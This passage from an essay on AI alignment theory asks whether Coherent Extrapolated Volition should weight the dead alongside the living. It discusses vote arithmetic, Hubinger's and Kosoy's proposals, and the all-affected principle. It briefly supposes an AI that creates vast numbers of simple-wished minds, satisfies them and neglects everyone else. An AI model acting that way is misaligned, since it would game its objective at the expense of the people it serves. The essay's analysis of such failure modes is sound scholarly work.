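If the living were 6% or 9% of the total, support would be 43% or 44.5%. The living could decide a majority vote only when the dead were almost evenly divided. If the living had 7% of the votes, a proposal that all of them supported would still need the votes of at least 46.2% of the dead. A proposal that more than 53.8% of the dead supported would pass even if every living person opposed it. Jefferson feared this situation, and saying that each dead person has just one voice among billions is no longer an adequate reply to him.

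CEV, however, weights people's volitions instead of simply counting them. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper defines *distance* as how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to the person as they are now. A fourteenth-century villager's extrapolated volition about gene editing would be very distant from her. Under his original rules, a volition's power to support a particular action falls much faster with distance than its power to oppose one. So the dead would have little power to make the AI do new things and more power to stop it. Anyone worried about hasty changes might welcome that, but the 90% of living people who wanted the proposal probably would not.

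Another possibility is Bostrom's "parliamentary model", which Arbital refers to. Each participant has a limited amount of influence and can use more of it on the decisions they care about most. The dead might use theirs on graves, sacred places and the survival of their descendants, and leave pensions and traffic rules to the living. The forest would still be contested, though, and the dead might come to care about modern affairs too, because an extrapolated villager who knew everything the AI knew could well form opinions about pensions.

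### People who died as infants

The arithmetic so far assumes that every dead person has a volition to count. PRB puts life expectancy at birth at only about 10 years for most of human history, which means that a great many children died very young. As a rough illustration, if everyone who survived childhood lived to 35 and everyone else died at the age of one, an average of 10 would mean that nearly three-quarters of those born died as infants.

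Designers could leave such people out because they never formed any views. This would give the living more weight in the example above. If half of the dead died too young to have views, and the rest still split 40 to 60, support for the proposal rises to 46.5% and it fails. If three-quarters died that young, support rises to 51.6% and it passes. What the AI does could therefore depend on an estimate of prehistoric infant deaths.

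Dennis would also have difficulty leaving out dead infants while including living ones. Only the living infants will be present in the future, but he no longer uses that to decide who counts.

He could instead let the extrapolation add Yudkowsky's fifty years of growing up, and assign each infant the volition of the adult she would have become. For an infant who died in 9000 BCE, the result depends almost entirely on where she spends those years. If she grows up among her own people, she will tend to share their outlook, which gives extra votes to the societies that lost the most children. If she grows up in an ideal household that the designers imagined, they have largely chosen her opinions.

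Yudkowsky's paper handles such cases with the idea of *spread*. A volition has spread when it could turn out in many different ways, and under his original rules this reduces its influence. An infant with thousands of possible future selves would have some influence where nearly all of them agreed, perhaps that children should not starve, and little elsewhere. This seems better than the alternatives, but it means that people who were equally included would not all have the same influence, and Dennis would have to accept that for perhaps half of his voters or more.

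### Other ways of weighting the dead

Someone who wants to include the dead but not be ruled by them could weight the votes differently. One option is to give each generation the same total weight, regardless of its size. Another is to reserve a fixed share of the votes for the dead. The table applies these rules to the same proposal, which 90% of the living and 40% of the dead support. The generational figure assumes that a generation lasts 25 years and that four generations are alive now.

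| Rule | Share held by the living | Support for the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equal vote each | 7% | 43.5% | Fails |
| Equal weight for each generation | About 0.05% | 40% | Fails |
| Half the votes for the dead | 50% | 65% | Passes |
| One-fifth of the votes for the dead | 80% | 80% | Passes |

Giving each generation equal weight would almost eliminate the influence of the living. Counting from PRB's starting date, there have been about 7,700 generations, most of which lived when the population was very small. People born before 50,000 BCE make up about 7% of everyone ever born, but they would hold 73% of the votes. Counting only generations since the invention of writing would be less extreme, but people who lived just before then would have the same complaint as the first sister.

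Giving the dead a fixed share of the votes solves the problem of their numbers. If they have half, the living can pass the proposal easily, and the dead can still defeat something most of them strongly oppose if the living are divided. But each dead person has about one-thirteenth of the influence of a living one. The sister who died at ten to midnight has far less say than the sister who died at ten past, so the argument from the date of death counts against this rule almost as much as against excluding her.

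The arguments for consulting the dead therefore support different rules. The hospital case and Chesterton's point about the accident of death support one person, one vote. If the reason is past sacrifices, each person's weight should depend on how much they gave up and for what. Burke's idea of a partnership best supports reserving a share for the dead, because business partners can hold equal stakes even if one is a large family and the other a single person. Similarly, each US state has two senators whatever its population. But Burke doesn't say how large the share should be, and the dead can't bargain over it, so the living would have to choose it and might choose a small one.

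### Past majorities and past wrongs

Many past societies accepted slavery, and many admired conquest. If their members hold most of the votes, the AI might bring back practices that almost everyone now regards as terrible.

CEV's supporters can reply, as they can about the Americans of 1800, that extrapolation should correct such errors. Yudkowsky notes that slavery once seemed normal and harmless. He wanted extrapolation to go far enough to discover which of our own practices would horrify us in the same way. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

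He also gives reasons to expect people's wishes to converge. Some disagreements depend on mistakes of fact, and others on poor reasoning or on impulses that people would rather not have. He argues that hatred tends to cancel out because the two sides in a feud want opposite outcomes. Roman hatred of Carthage and Carthaginian hatred of Rome, for example, would have little combined effect, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, would add up.

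Slavery is a harder case than a feud. A Roman slave owner and a Carthaginian one might want each other's cities destroyed but both support slavery, so their support for it would add up. However, the objection is based on what past societies accepted, which often means what their free men accepted. A base of everyone who has ever lived would also give votes to enslaved people, the conquered, and women, most of whom nobody asked at the time. Some enslaved people may have objected only to their own enslavement and not to slavery in general, but extrapolation would have to change their views less than their owners' to reach opposition to slavery.

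A critic could propose including only those past people whose morals were good enough. Gwern suspects that something like this already happens. He says we listen to Jefferson because he was partly right about slavery, and ignore a Southern planter who wasn't. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of selection for the living. He strongly disliked weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness, which he thought smacked of disenfranchisement. He also argued that if our best people were not good enough, they too would need extrapolating, so one might as well extrapolate everyone. A defender of CEV who applied a moral test only to the dead would have to explain why the living were exempt.

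All of this depends on extrapolation working. A conqueror might have no false beliefs about the people he kills, know that they suffer and love their children, and still not care. More facts wouldn't change him, and it is uncertain whether more arguments would. A method that left him as he was would also leave some living people as they are, so excluding the dead wouldn't remove the danger.

Such people could be dangerous under the wrong rules even if they were a small minority. A 2023 note on Arbital describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in Bostrom's original parliamentary proposal, in which the participants negotiate knowing that if they can't agree, one of them will be chosen at random to be dictator. Suppose 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The others would give up almost anything to avoid a 1% chance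 of it, so the 1% could take control of the whole future. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out random dictatorship as a starting point. Because the danger depends on the percentage of such people, adding the 109 billion dead makes it worse only if cruelty that survives extrapolation was more common among them than it is now. It may have been, but the example shows that the design would be unsafe even if only living people were included.

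### Whether including the dead would change the outcome

The reply about slavery creates a difficulty for the people who use it. If extrapolation corrects the errors of every age, so that Romans, medieval villagers and modern people end up wanting much the same things, the AI could consult only the living and reach the same result with far less work. If past and present volitions remain far apart, including the dead could change the result a great deal, but many living people would see the changes as the old errors in a new form.

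Yudkowsky's writing allows that people's wishes might converge or might not. He lists reasons for them to converge, but on Arbital he thinks it unlikely that every human embodies the same moral questions. He compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self. People who start in different foothills may reach different peaks. He even expected different possible futures of Fred, his hunter-gatherer, to lead to different AIs.

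Dennis has a good reply about fairness, because the same dilemma applies to any group. If women's extrapolated volitions match men's, an AI could consult only men and lose nothing. If they don't match, including women would change the outcome, and some men would object. Neither possibility justifies leaving women out. Whether people have a claim to be consulted doesn't depend on whether their answers would be surprising. But the reply assumes that the dead have such a claim, and the dilemma doesn't settle whether they do.

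The first half of the dilemma also has a gap. CEV allows for how people would change one another's minds, so if the dead are in the base, living people's volitions develop partly in response to theirs. A modern developer might come to care about the forest after hearing from the villagers, and the villagers might come to accept losing some of it. Everyone would then agree, but on something the living would not have reached by themselves. To show that the dead are unnecessary, a critic has to show both that everyone would converge and that the living alone would reach the same agreement.

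The other half is weaker than it looks, because CEV may leave alone any matter on which the living and the dead remain divided. That is less alarming than rule by the dead, and the dead would gain less from their numbers than it may seem, because only the living can still act. If the AI takes no position on the forest, living people can still cut it down and the villagers can't stop them. To protect it, the AI would have to count the villagers' opposition as a reason to intervene, and the living majority would then have grounds to complain.

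The dilemma is a stronger objection to another reason for including the dead, that they might protect the future against the blind spots of our own time. They can do this only if they still disagree with us after extrapolation and are right. Suppose most of the dead, fully informed, insist on keeping the forest, and most of the living, equally informed, still want the houses. The villagers may have noticed something that modern people have lost the ability to value, or the extrapolation may have failed to remove an old mistake. The designers can't tell which has happened from the disagreement alone, and they belong to one of the two groups that disagree.

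## The view that the living should decide who else is consulted

Designers who can't tell whether the villagers or the developers are right about the forest could leave the question to somebody else. The dead can't decide it, so the natural choice is to go by what the living would decide if they knew more and had thought longer.

This view has two versions. In the first, the AI consults only living people, and the dead count for as much as the living would want on reflection. In the second, the AI uses the extrapolated volitions of the living only to decide which minds count, then consults all of those minds, including any dead people who qualify.

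The two versions can lead to different results for the forest. Under the first, the trees survive if the living, after reflection, care enough about the villagers to give up the housing. Under the second, the living need only accept that the volitions of people like the villagers should count. The villagers' own opposition then counts, however much the living want to build.

### How much the dead matter to the living

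Yudkowsky's suggestion that a supermajority of the living could add Leo Szilard belongs to the first version, because the living make the final decision. They can add him, honour some of his wishes without adding him, or do neither. Arbital's discussion of animals gives a reason for leaving such choices to the living. Designers who write a group into the base make permanent a judgment that people might give up after more thought. If adding the group is right, and almost everyone would come to see that, their extrapolated volitions will add it anyway. Yudkowsky concludes that if they wouldn't add it, adding it wasn't right.

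That conclusion depends on his theory of ethics, in which a speaker who calls something right is saying that their own extrapolated volition favours it. If the living say it is right to leave out the villagers, and their extrapolated volitions agree, then what they say is true. But a villager who said the opposite could also have said something true, since she was talking about her own volition. The theory shows only that the living would be making no mistake by their own standard, which doesn't help much in deciding whose standard to use.

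Yudkowsky's other reason is that if you want animals protected and most people don't care, you should have to use up some of your own influence over the AI to protect them. The same would go for a woman who wants her great-grandmother's grave left alone. She would probably get her way, because a grave takes up little room. But many people want the land the forest stands on, and hardly anyone alive feels strongly about the forest, so its few defenders might use up all their influence and still lose.

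### Letting the living define the group

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed the second version in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. He would run CEV twice. The first run would use whatever living people were available to decide only which "mathematical objects" count as human. The second would use everyone in that class to work out what the AI should pursue.

Chess illustrates what he means by mathematical objects. Anyone who knows the rules can say whether a list of moves is a legal game, even if nobody has ever played it. Similarly, the living could say whether a complete description of a mind describes a human being without knowing whether that person is alive, is dead or was never born. A broad definition would include all of them. If the living added that a member must have been born before the system starts, they would get Dennis's group of everyone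 who has ever lived.

Hubinger starts from one of Yudkowsky's own aims, that people should have no motive to fight over who builds the AI. He thinks a base of living people falls short of this aim, because someone could still change the base by prolonging only the lives of people whose values they like. He also objects that chance decides who is alive on the day, as it did for the two sisters. And he worries about "tyrannies of the present", policies that are radically unjust to future people or to people who might have existed. He accepts that ordinary CEV might arrive at the same two steps if everyone in it thought as he does, but he wants to set them in advance to remove bad incentives.

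In *evhub's shortform*, Hubinger also considered how humanity should divide its resources if superintelligent AI arrives and all goes well. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, replied that a tyranny of the present makes perfect sense, because it is rational for people alive now to pursue what they want. She thinks utilitarians who want to benefit others should use their own share of the resources. If they insisted that she contribute some of hers, she would regard that as a breach of cooperation, which would give people like her a reason to stop cooperating in return.

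This is a harsher version of Yudkowsky's point about cost. It assumes that everything already belongs to the living, so any share for the dead would be a gift. Dennis would say that the villagers already have a share and that the living would be taking it. Kosoy's argument can't settle this dispute because it assumes from the start who holds the shares.

Hubinger's own proposal has a weak point in its first run, because the living would know that everyone they admitted would help choose the AI's goals. CEV works from what people want, so if the living didn't want to share control with 109 billion dead people, they could define "human" to suit themselves, perhaps as a mind shaped by a society with electricity.

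Designers might prevent this by borrowing an idea from Arbital. When the project's contributors vote on whether to accept the result of everyone's CEV, the system is meant to disregard their strategic reasons, such as a hope that rejecting a tolerable result will produce a better one. It could also disregard any view about who is human that depends on how the newcomers would vote. But strategic views are sometimes hard to separate from sincere ones. Someone might sincerely believe that a mind with no concern for others lacks something essential to being a person, and that belief is partly about what the mind would vote for.

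### Changing the base by changing who is alive

Suppose a government expects an AI to consult everyone alive on a certain day, and kills 10 million members of a minority of 100 million before then. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the minority's share of those consulted falls from 1.22% to 1.10%. A wealthy sect could increase its own share without violence by paying for medical care only for its members.

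One commenter replied to Hubinger that people can already change the living population through war and murder, and that some already have reasons to. In the exchange about resources, Kosoy doubts that enough time remains before superintelligence for a wasteful race between living people to become serious, and she thinks they could agree to avoid one. She is surely right about individuals, since keeping one ally alive adds only one voice in 8.2 billion. Mass killing is different because a government that did it, even for other reasons, would take away its victims' influence over the AI and increase its own.

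A rule can deter people only if they expect it. Hubinger gives this as his reason for thinking about the division of resources now, before anyone has a superintelligence to ask. This reasoning is in tension with his general advice on CEV, which is to leave such questions as far as possible to future people and, ideally, to future AIs. If a future AI decided that murdered people keep their votes, that decision would not have deterred a murderer who had no reason to expect it.

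The commenter also suggests fixing the base as everyone alive at one exact moment. This may be necessary anyway, because the calculation might never settle if the AI had to redo it whenever people were born, grew up or died. Choosing a moment in the past would prevent manipulation better than announcing a date two years away, because people would have those two years to change who will be alive, but nobody can change who was alive at a past date.

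But choosing a date before the system starts would include people who have since died. If designers chose 1 January 2026 for a system that starts four years later, about 236 million of the people consulted would have died before it existed, based on the roughly 59 million deaths a year implied by PRB's figures. A defender of this rule could then no longer say that only the living should be consulted.

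| Who is consulted | Can killing opponents change it? | Can prolonging allies' lives change it? | Can having more children change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive when the system starts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone alive on a date already past | No | No | No |
| Everyone born before the system starts | No | No | Yes |
| Every possible human | No | No | No |

Setting a date in the past blocks all three methods without requiring anyone to define a human being, so the worry about manipulation is little reason to prefer Hubinger's proposal to this simpler one. His complaint about chance is a reason to prefer his proposal, because any date will fall between the deaths of some pair of sisters.

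Manipulation would be much easier if the base included digital minds, which people or an AI might copy easily. Moret describes how, once the system is running, an AI that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of minds with simple wishes, satisfy those wishes, and neglect everyone else's. He proposes that the AI act at each moment only on the volitions of those who exist at that moment. Existing members would then decide which minds to create, and since their volitions would be extrapolated with knowledge of the rule, they could avoid creating enough new minds to outvote them. The rule would still exclude the dead, because people leave the base when they cease to exist.

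### People in other quantum branches

Hubinger's concern about chance extends beyond the dead. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose an atom decays and its radiation causes a mutation that gives a woman cancer, and she dies a year before the AI starts. In a branch where the atom did not decay, she is alive and has a say. Hubinger doubts that such an accident should matter morally, so he asks about people in nearby branches as well as those who recently died or were about to be born.

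The case for including this woman doesn't depend on the many-worlds interpretation, because she could easily have lived even if there is only one world. The interpretation matters more for people who never existed in our branch, who could greatly outnumber our own dead.

One commenter replying to Hubinger warns that this might let people from very strange branches dominate the result. The commenter imagines a branch where an AI has built a New Rome whose people want us to create their gods here to win converts. The Romans can bargain for this, and our AI needn't give them a star simply because they are human. No message can pass between the branches, so each side would have to predict what the other would accept and then keep to the deal. Few of the dead could have made such a bargain, since a fourteenth-century villager, for example, knew nothing about AI and could not have predicted what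 one would offer her.

The same commenter is more open to including people who died recently, but has no good theory of how much weight to give them. The commenter also suggests admitting only humans whose values are compatible with our branch, but calls this definition weak and arbitrary. Another problem is that it would let the living exclude any past society whose values they disliked.

### A vote on who may vote

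Democracies settle many disputes by voting, but a vote needs an electorate. In a 1983 essay, the political theorist Frederick Whelan used the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of choosing that electorate democratically. Suppose a province wants to leave a country, and both sides agree to hold a referendum. The province would leave if only its residents voted, but stay if the whole country did. The two sides could first vote on who should take part, but they would also have to decide who could take part in that vote.

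Both versions of the view stop the regress by having the living vote first. The designers make that choice, although they turned to the living to avoid deciding the matter themselves. One commenter on Hubinger's proposal would start with roughly all humans above some level of development who are alive at a chosen future moment, then let the group grow or shrink as its members' extrapolated volitions directed. The commenter suspects that the weight given to distant ancestors would be about the same wherever the process began.

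A small example shows why that might not happen. Five living people are considering two groups of dead people, B and C. All five want to include B, which has six members, and exclude C. Everyone in B wants to include C.

| Procedure | Vote on C | Who is consulted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The living vote on both groups | 0 for, 5 against | The living and B |
| The living admit B, then the living and B vote on C | 6 for, 5 against | The living, B and C |
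| The same, but admission needs a two-thirds majority | 6 for, 5 against, so C falls short with 54.5% | The living and B |
| The living foresee a simple-majority vote on C and keep B out | None | The living |

Nobody changes their mind about C between the first row and the second. The living admitted B because they thought B belonged, and C was admitted as a result. If the living were extrapolated people, they would foresee this, just as Moret expects his extrapolated volitions to foresee the effects of creating new minds. They might then reject B even though all five of them think B should be included. A two-thirds rule would avoid this problem here, but not if B had ten members, because B would then hold ten of the fifteen votes.

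If the group can also remove members, B's six members in the example could vote out the five people who let them in. With actual population numbers, if the living admitted all the dead on equal terms in the first round, the dead would hold about 93% of the votes in the second.

Hubinger's proposal avoids this by allowing only one round, in which the living define the class permanently. That gives the result in the first row, but B could still complain that nobody consulted it about C.

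### Whether to fix the procedure in advance

The commenter who would let the group grow and shrink also thinks Hubinger's fixed first step could cause some of the fighting Hubinger wants to prevent. A powerful faction that disliked the step would have a reason to seize control and change it before anyone ran the system. Factions already have many ordinary reasons to seek power, but letting CEV itself decide membership should at least add fewer new ones.

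This is plausible as long as nobody can predict what the flexible procedure would decide. But the procedure still needs a starting group and a rule for admitting others, and in the example of the five living people, those choices determined the result. A faction that worked this out would have a reason to seize control of those choices too.

Another commenter agrees with Hubinger that someone should first settle who is consulted, but thinks writing this into the design would achieve little. He argues that if the living were too selfish or careless to do it unprompted, they would also neglect hundreds of other steps he considers essential. Even people with similar values might reach very different conclusions because of details that seemed trivial at the start. He imagines two slightly different methods of deliberation, each leading to a kind and friendly future, and finds it plausible that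 the best future by one method would be worth less than a tenth as much by the standards of the other.

Others in the discussion draw different lessons from this. One thinks people should be happy with many different futures, and that choosing among them will always be somewhat arbitrary. Another thinks CEV is a bad goal because they expect people's values to grow further apart as constraints on them disappear, so that it will always matter who runs the procedure.

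If all procedures are partly arbitrary, arbitrariness can't be a special objection to including the dead. Some procedures can still be fairer than others. A country can hold its election on almost any day, but it can't justify letting only men vote by saying that all rules are partly arbitrary.

### Whether the goodwill of the living is enough

The commenter who proposed an exact moment was not worried about the people it left out, reasoning that members of the base have preferences about past and future people and the AI will take those into account. This should be enough, in the commenter's view, to prevent radical injustice, even if the result isn't perfectly fair. Moret uses the example of a men-only CEV to argue that such goodwill is insecure, and gives two reasons to expect that it would fail animals more badly than women.

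People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and animals are more distant from humans in almost every way than other humans are. Humans have also caused animals immense suffering for the small benefit of enjoying the taste of meat. Moret asks readers to imagine a world in which men had treated everyone else that badly. A CEV that consulted only men would look much more dangerous in that world than it does in ours.

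These reasons apply to some of the dead more than others. A woman whose father died last year will probably care more about his wishes than about those of a stranger on another continent, but she is unlikely to feel much for a villager who died in 1350. The living have also treated the dead inconsistently. People carry out wills and tend war graves, but as Gwern recounts, Europeans burned mummies for fuel.

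Neglect can't make the dead suffer, but one of the dangers Moret describes does involve the past. An AI might run huge numbers of detailed simulations of human history, and the people in them might suffer. But the victims would be the simulated people, who would enter his base as soon as they existed, and their volitions would weigh heavily against the suffering. The dead have no such protection, because if the living neglect them, no victim will ever join the base to correct the mistake.

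Moret also argues from uncertainty. He would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, since some chance of harm is worse than none. Dennis could likewise say that the AI should consult the villagers as long as there is some chance that felling the forest would wrong them. Giving them full weight on a small chance would be hard on living people who need homes, so he might multiply each dead person's vote by the chance that the dead can be wronged. At 5%, the 109 billion dead would count as much as 5.45 billion living people and have 40% of the total weight. Above about 7.5%, they would outweigh the living. Even someone who thinks the dead probably have no interests might therefore have to give them a lot of influence, unless there is another reason to discount their votes.

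He also argues from the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to a say in it. Who is affected can depend on which option wins, which nobody knows beforehand, so the principle may not solve the boundary problem, even though it seems to identify an electorate without a vote. Whether the dead have a claim also depends on whether anything that happens now can affect their interests.

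Moret warns designers against relying on what feels acceptable at the time. He thinks that if people in an earlier period had chosen whose values to include, they would have left out many powerless humans and seen nothing wrong with it. Leaving out the dead may feel acceptable now for no better reason. The comparison doesn't show that leaving them out is wrong, though, since a society devoted to its ancestors would have felt just as comfortable including them.

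He does not think designers should always press for the wider base. If some of the people in charge strongly preferred standard CEV, pushing to include animals could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than before. Advocates for the dead run a similar risk. The living might readily agree to leave graves alone and keep a few old forests, but they could become less generous if asked to give the dead 93% of the votes.

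## Defining the group by its causal relation to the system

If the living decide who else to consult, somebody still has to choose the first voters. Designers could try to avoid that choice by setting a factual test and including everyone who passes it. They could include the people the AI affects, the people who affected the AI, or the people whose minds the AI cannot change. But they would still have to pick the test, and these three give different results for people who died before the AI existed. The first seems to exclude all of them. The second includes nearly all of them, because they affected the AI at least by accident, and the third includes them all, because the AI can't change what they thought.

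### People the AI affects

Moret's democratic argument for consulting animals and digital minds rests on the *all-affected principle* from political theory, the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024).

The difficulty is that the decision itself can determine who is affected. Suppose the AI has to put new housing either in the old forest or on a meadow across the valley. Only the people living beside the chosen site will find their surroundings changed, so the principle, taken strictly, gives a say only to them.

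In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin used this problem to distinguish the people a decision *actually* affects from those it could *possibly* affect. Lagerspetz (2015) sets out the argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Goodin thought the principle made sense only if it covered possible effects. But people could spend almost any dollar or hour on something else, so almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted that, in principle, virtually everyone in the world should therefore have a vote on virtually everything.

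Others have tried to stop short of this. David Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the version based on actual effects. In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* (2024), Angell says a person has a stake in a decision if at least one available option would help or harm her interests compared with leaving things as they are. By that definition, both groups of neighbours have a stake in the housing, but a farmer on another continent probably doesn't.

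Goodin admitted that his conclusion was impractical. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, points out that a principle can be the right ideal even if nobody can use it to make decisions. A very capable AI would make the ideal more practical, because a system that could model eight billion people could consult all of them about everything, at least in the sense that CEV consults anyone. It could also help or harm anyone alive, so everyone alive would belong to the base on Goodin's version, and probably on the others too.

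The dead seem to fall outside every group defined this way. On the usual causal reading, a decision affects people if it changes their situation, for instance by changing the options open to them. A villager who died in 1350 has no situation left to change. Including everyone the AI could affect wouldn't add her either, because none of its options would change her situation. This assumes that the dead can't be affected, which some philosophers deny.

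Bengtson (2020), in *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle*, argues that the principle does include the dead. One of his reasons is that laws can still apply to them, whether or not anything can harm them. Angell discusses Bengtson's example of Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after his death. If a country voted on whether to keep the law that allowed this, Bengtson thinks Jobs would have a claim to take part, even if he had never cared about the patents. Angell replies that a person who doesn't care, and whom the law neither helps nor harms, has no stake in the vote. Even if Bengtson is right, his argument would give the villager little claim, since no present law gives her any powers. It would mainly cover people who left patents, wills or something similar, and only when the AI was making decisions about the laws that govern them.

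### Giving people a say in proportion to their stake

Angell and several other theorists think people should have more say in a decision the more it affects them. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value between the possible outcomes for that person. If a family's life would be worth 8 with a new house and 3 without one, its stake is 5. A neighbour whose life would be worth 6 or 5 has a stake of 1. If nothing that happens after the villager's death can make her life better or worse, her stake is 0.

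This version deals well with the two sisters who die on either side of midnight. Angell roughly estimates a person's stake in a decision by how long they will live under it. The sister who dies at ten past midnight will live under the AI for ten minutes, so she would have about one three-millionth of the weight of a young woman with sixty years ahead of her. The sister who dies at ten to midnight would have none. Because the sisters are in almost the same position and their weights differ only slightly, Dennis could no longer complain that the designers had drawn a sharp line between them.

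Weighting votes by age also takes influence away from the old. Angell considers the objection that everyone should have equal power over a whole lifetime, and replies that age weighting can respect this, because people would have heavier votes when young and lighter ones later, and the totals could be equal. That works for a series of elections, but if designers set an AI's goals only once, today's eighty-year-olds would get a lighter vote without ever having had the heavier one.

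A child born ten years after the system starts should have a strong claim to be counted under this rule, since she may live with the AI for eighty years, but Tännsjö would disagree. He argues that major political decisions alter who has children with whom, and when, so within a few generations they determine which people exist. Someone who would never have been born under a different policy can't complain that this one made her worse off, provided her life is worth living. He concludes that the policy did not affect her in the ordinary sense of the word. Within a year or two, an AI that reorganised the world might start to change who is born.

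If Tännsjö is right, defenders of the standard base have the explanation they lacked for leaving this child out. But his argument covers only what the AI does before she is conceived. The AI will keep acting throughout her life, and many of its later decisions could leave her better or worse off. The argument doesn't apply to the dead, who existed whatever the AI does and seem to have no stake only because their lives are over.

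### Whether including unaffected people does any harm

Goodin thought it harmless to give votes to people with nothing at stake, because they would have no reason to prefer one side and so would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz tests this with a decision that affects 1,000 people but in which a million others also vote. On Goodin's assumption, about half of the million would vote each way, leaving the 1,000 to decide the result.

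But random votes do not cancel exactly. If a million people each toss a coin, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 1,000. If the people with something at stake split 600 to 400, a majority of 200, adding those million random votes would overturn the result about 42% of the time. Random votes from 109 billion dead people would typically produce a gap of about 330,000, which hardly matters among 8.2 billion living voters unless they are almost evenly divided.

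Lagerspetz himself objects that people without a stake vote on old prejudices, trivial interests or what he calls "nosy" preferences about how others live, rather than at random. The people who held the forest sacred would certainly not vote at random. If they have no interests at stake, their wish to keep the trees is a preference about other people's surroundings, and the dead far outnumber the living. Anyone who accepts both the all-affected principle and the view that death ends a person's interests therefore lacks a reason to include the dead and also has a reason to exclude them.

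Lagerspetz also regards the principle as a right to participate, which only people capable of political action can have. Appointing someone to speak for the unborn might improve a decision, but the unborn would not be taking part, because they cannot authorise their representative. The same is true of the dead. This matters less for CEV, which doesn't depend on anyone taking part in Lagerspetz's sense. The system would also model the volitions of living people, most of whom would never have authorised it, though they could object to the results.

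### People who affected the AI

A *precursor* is an agent whose choices could have affected whether the AI came to exist or run. Vanessa Kosoy, who defended the living's right to pursue what they want, based a design for aligning AI on precursors, called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). The design is a set of mathematical definitions for an AI that nobody has built. The AI would form hypotheses about the whole world as seen from outside, with itself as one part. These hypotheses would cover physical facts and what every possible program would output.

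In outline, the AI would:

1. find out which programs are running in the world, or have run there;
2. work out which of them are agents, and infer each agent's *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score according to how well it serves the agent's goals;
3. keep the agents that are precursors;
4. pick out the humans among them;
5. choose which of those humans to assist, combine their utility functions and act on the result.

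In the first step, the AI works out whether the world would look different if a program had given a different output. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, illustrates this with a program that checks whether a particular huge number is prime. If something in the world would be different had the program answered "false" instead of "true", then something must be running it. Kosoy treats minds as programs as well. Suppose a fourteenth-century villager decided to spare an oak. If her mind had decided differently, the oak would have fallen, so the program that was her mind ran in the fourteenth century.

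The second step requires a way to measure how well a program pursues a goal. The summary gives this formula:

g(G|U) = −log Pr<sub>π∈ξ</sub>[U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G\*)]

- G is the agent, and U is the utility function that the AI is testing as an account of the agent's goals.
- A policy is a complete rule for how to act, whatever the agent observes. G\* is the policy the agent actually follows.
- ⌈G⌉ is the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Observations come in across it and actions go out.
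- ξ is the set of policies the agent could have followed, and π is one of them picked at random.
- U(⌈G⌉, π) is how good the outcome would be, according to U, if policy π were running inside that boundary.
- Pr is the probability that the random policy does at least as well as the agent's own.
- The minus sign and the logarithm turn a small probability into a high score.

Suppose a village holds ten votes on its forest, some on plans to protect trees and some on plans to fell them, in no particular order. One villager has the deciding vote each time and always votes for more trees. There are 1,024 ways to cast ten votes, and only hers keeps that many trees standing. If U is "keep the trees", the probability that votes cast at random would do as well as hers is 1/1,024, and her score, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, is 10.

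A utility function that only listed her ten votes, and gave its maximum value only to those votes, would also score 10. To rule out such explanations, Kosoy subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies U. The list takes about ten bits, so its score falls to 0. If "keep the trees" took four bits, it would score 6, and the AI would judge it 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, times as likely as the list to be what the villager was pursuing. A realistic utility function would take far more than four bits, but people also make far more than ten choices in their lives.

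The difference g(G|U) − K(U) measures how strongly a program counts as an agent. Without subtracting K(U), a table would count as a very strong agent, because nothing better achieves the goal of being exactly that table.

This procedure is meant to infer what people were pursuing, which isn't quite their extrapolated volition. If the villager protected the forest because she thought felling it would spread disease, the AI might infer that she wanted her neighbours to stay healthy. It could then cut down the trees and provide medicine. But unlike CEV, the outline doesn't consider what she would want if she heard new arguments or grew into a different person. Whether PreDCA leaves enough room for people's morals to develop is an open question.

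### Which of the dead are precursors

In the first version of the proposal, the AI follows a combination of the utility functions of all its human precursors. Kosoy recognised that these precursors could include every human who ever lived, and perhaps some of our hominid relatives. The definition would include the dead without a separate argument that they deserve a say.

An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy that would have stopped the AI's source code from running. I. J. Good qualifies if the project grew out of his ideas, because he could have kept them to himself. The fourteenth-century villager very probably qualifies too. If she had married someone else, different children would have been born, and their choices would have changed who was born after them. Tännsjö quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that three centuries after a community chooses between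 two social policies, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other. One woman's marriage would affect later births more slowly, but almost seven centuries have passed. A different set of programmers would be very unlikely to have written exactly the same code.

Oddly, people pass this test more easily the longer ago they lived, because the effects of a small change have had more time to spread. An infant who died in 9000 BCE could have prevented the AI by crying at a different moment, but an infant who died last week in a remote village probably could not have affected its code. Infants might still be excluded at an earlier step if they pursue goals too weakly to count as agents.

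Who qualifies as a precursor depends on what counts as the same AI. Kosoy's definition refers to particular source code. If it referred to any system of roughly this kind, most of the dead would not be precursors, because someone would have built such a system without them.

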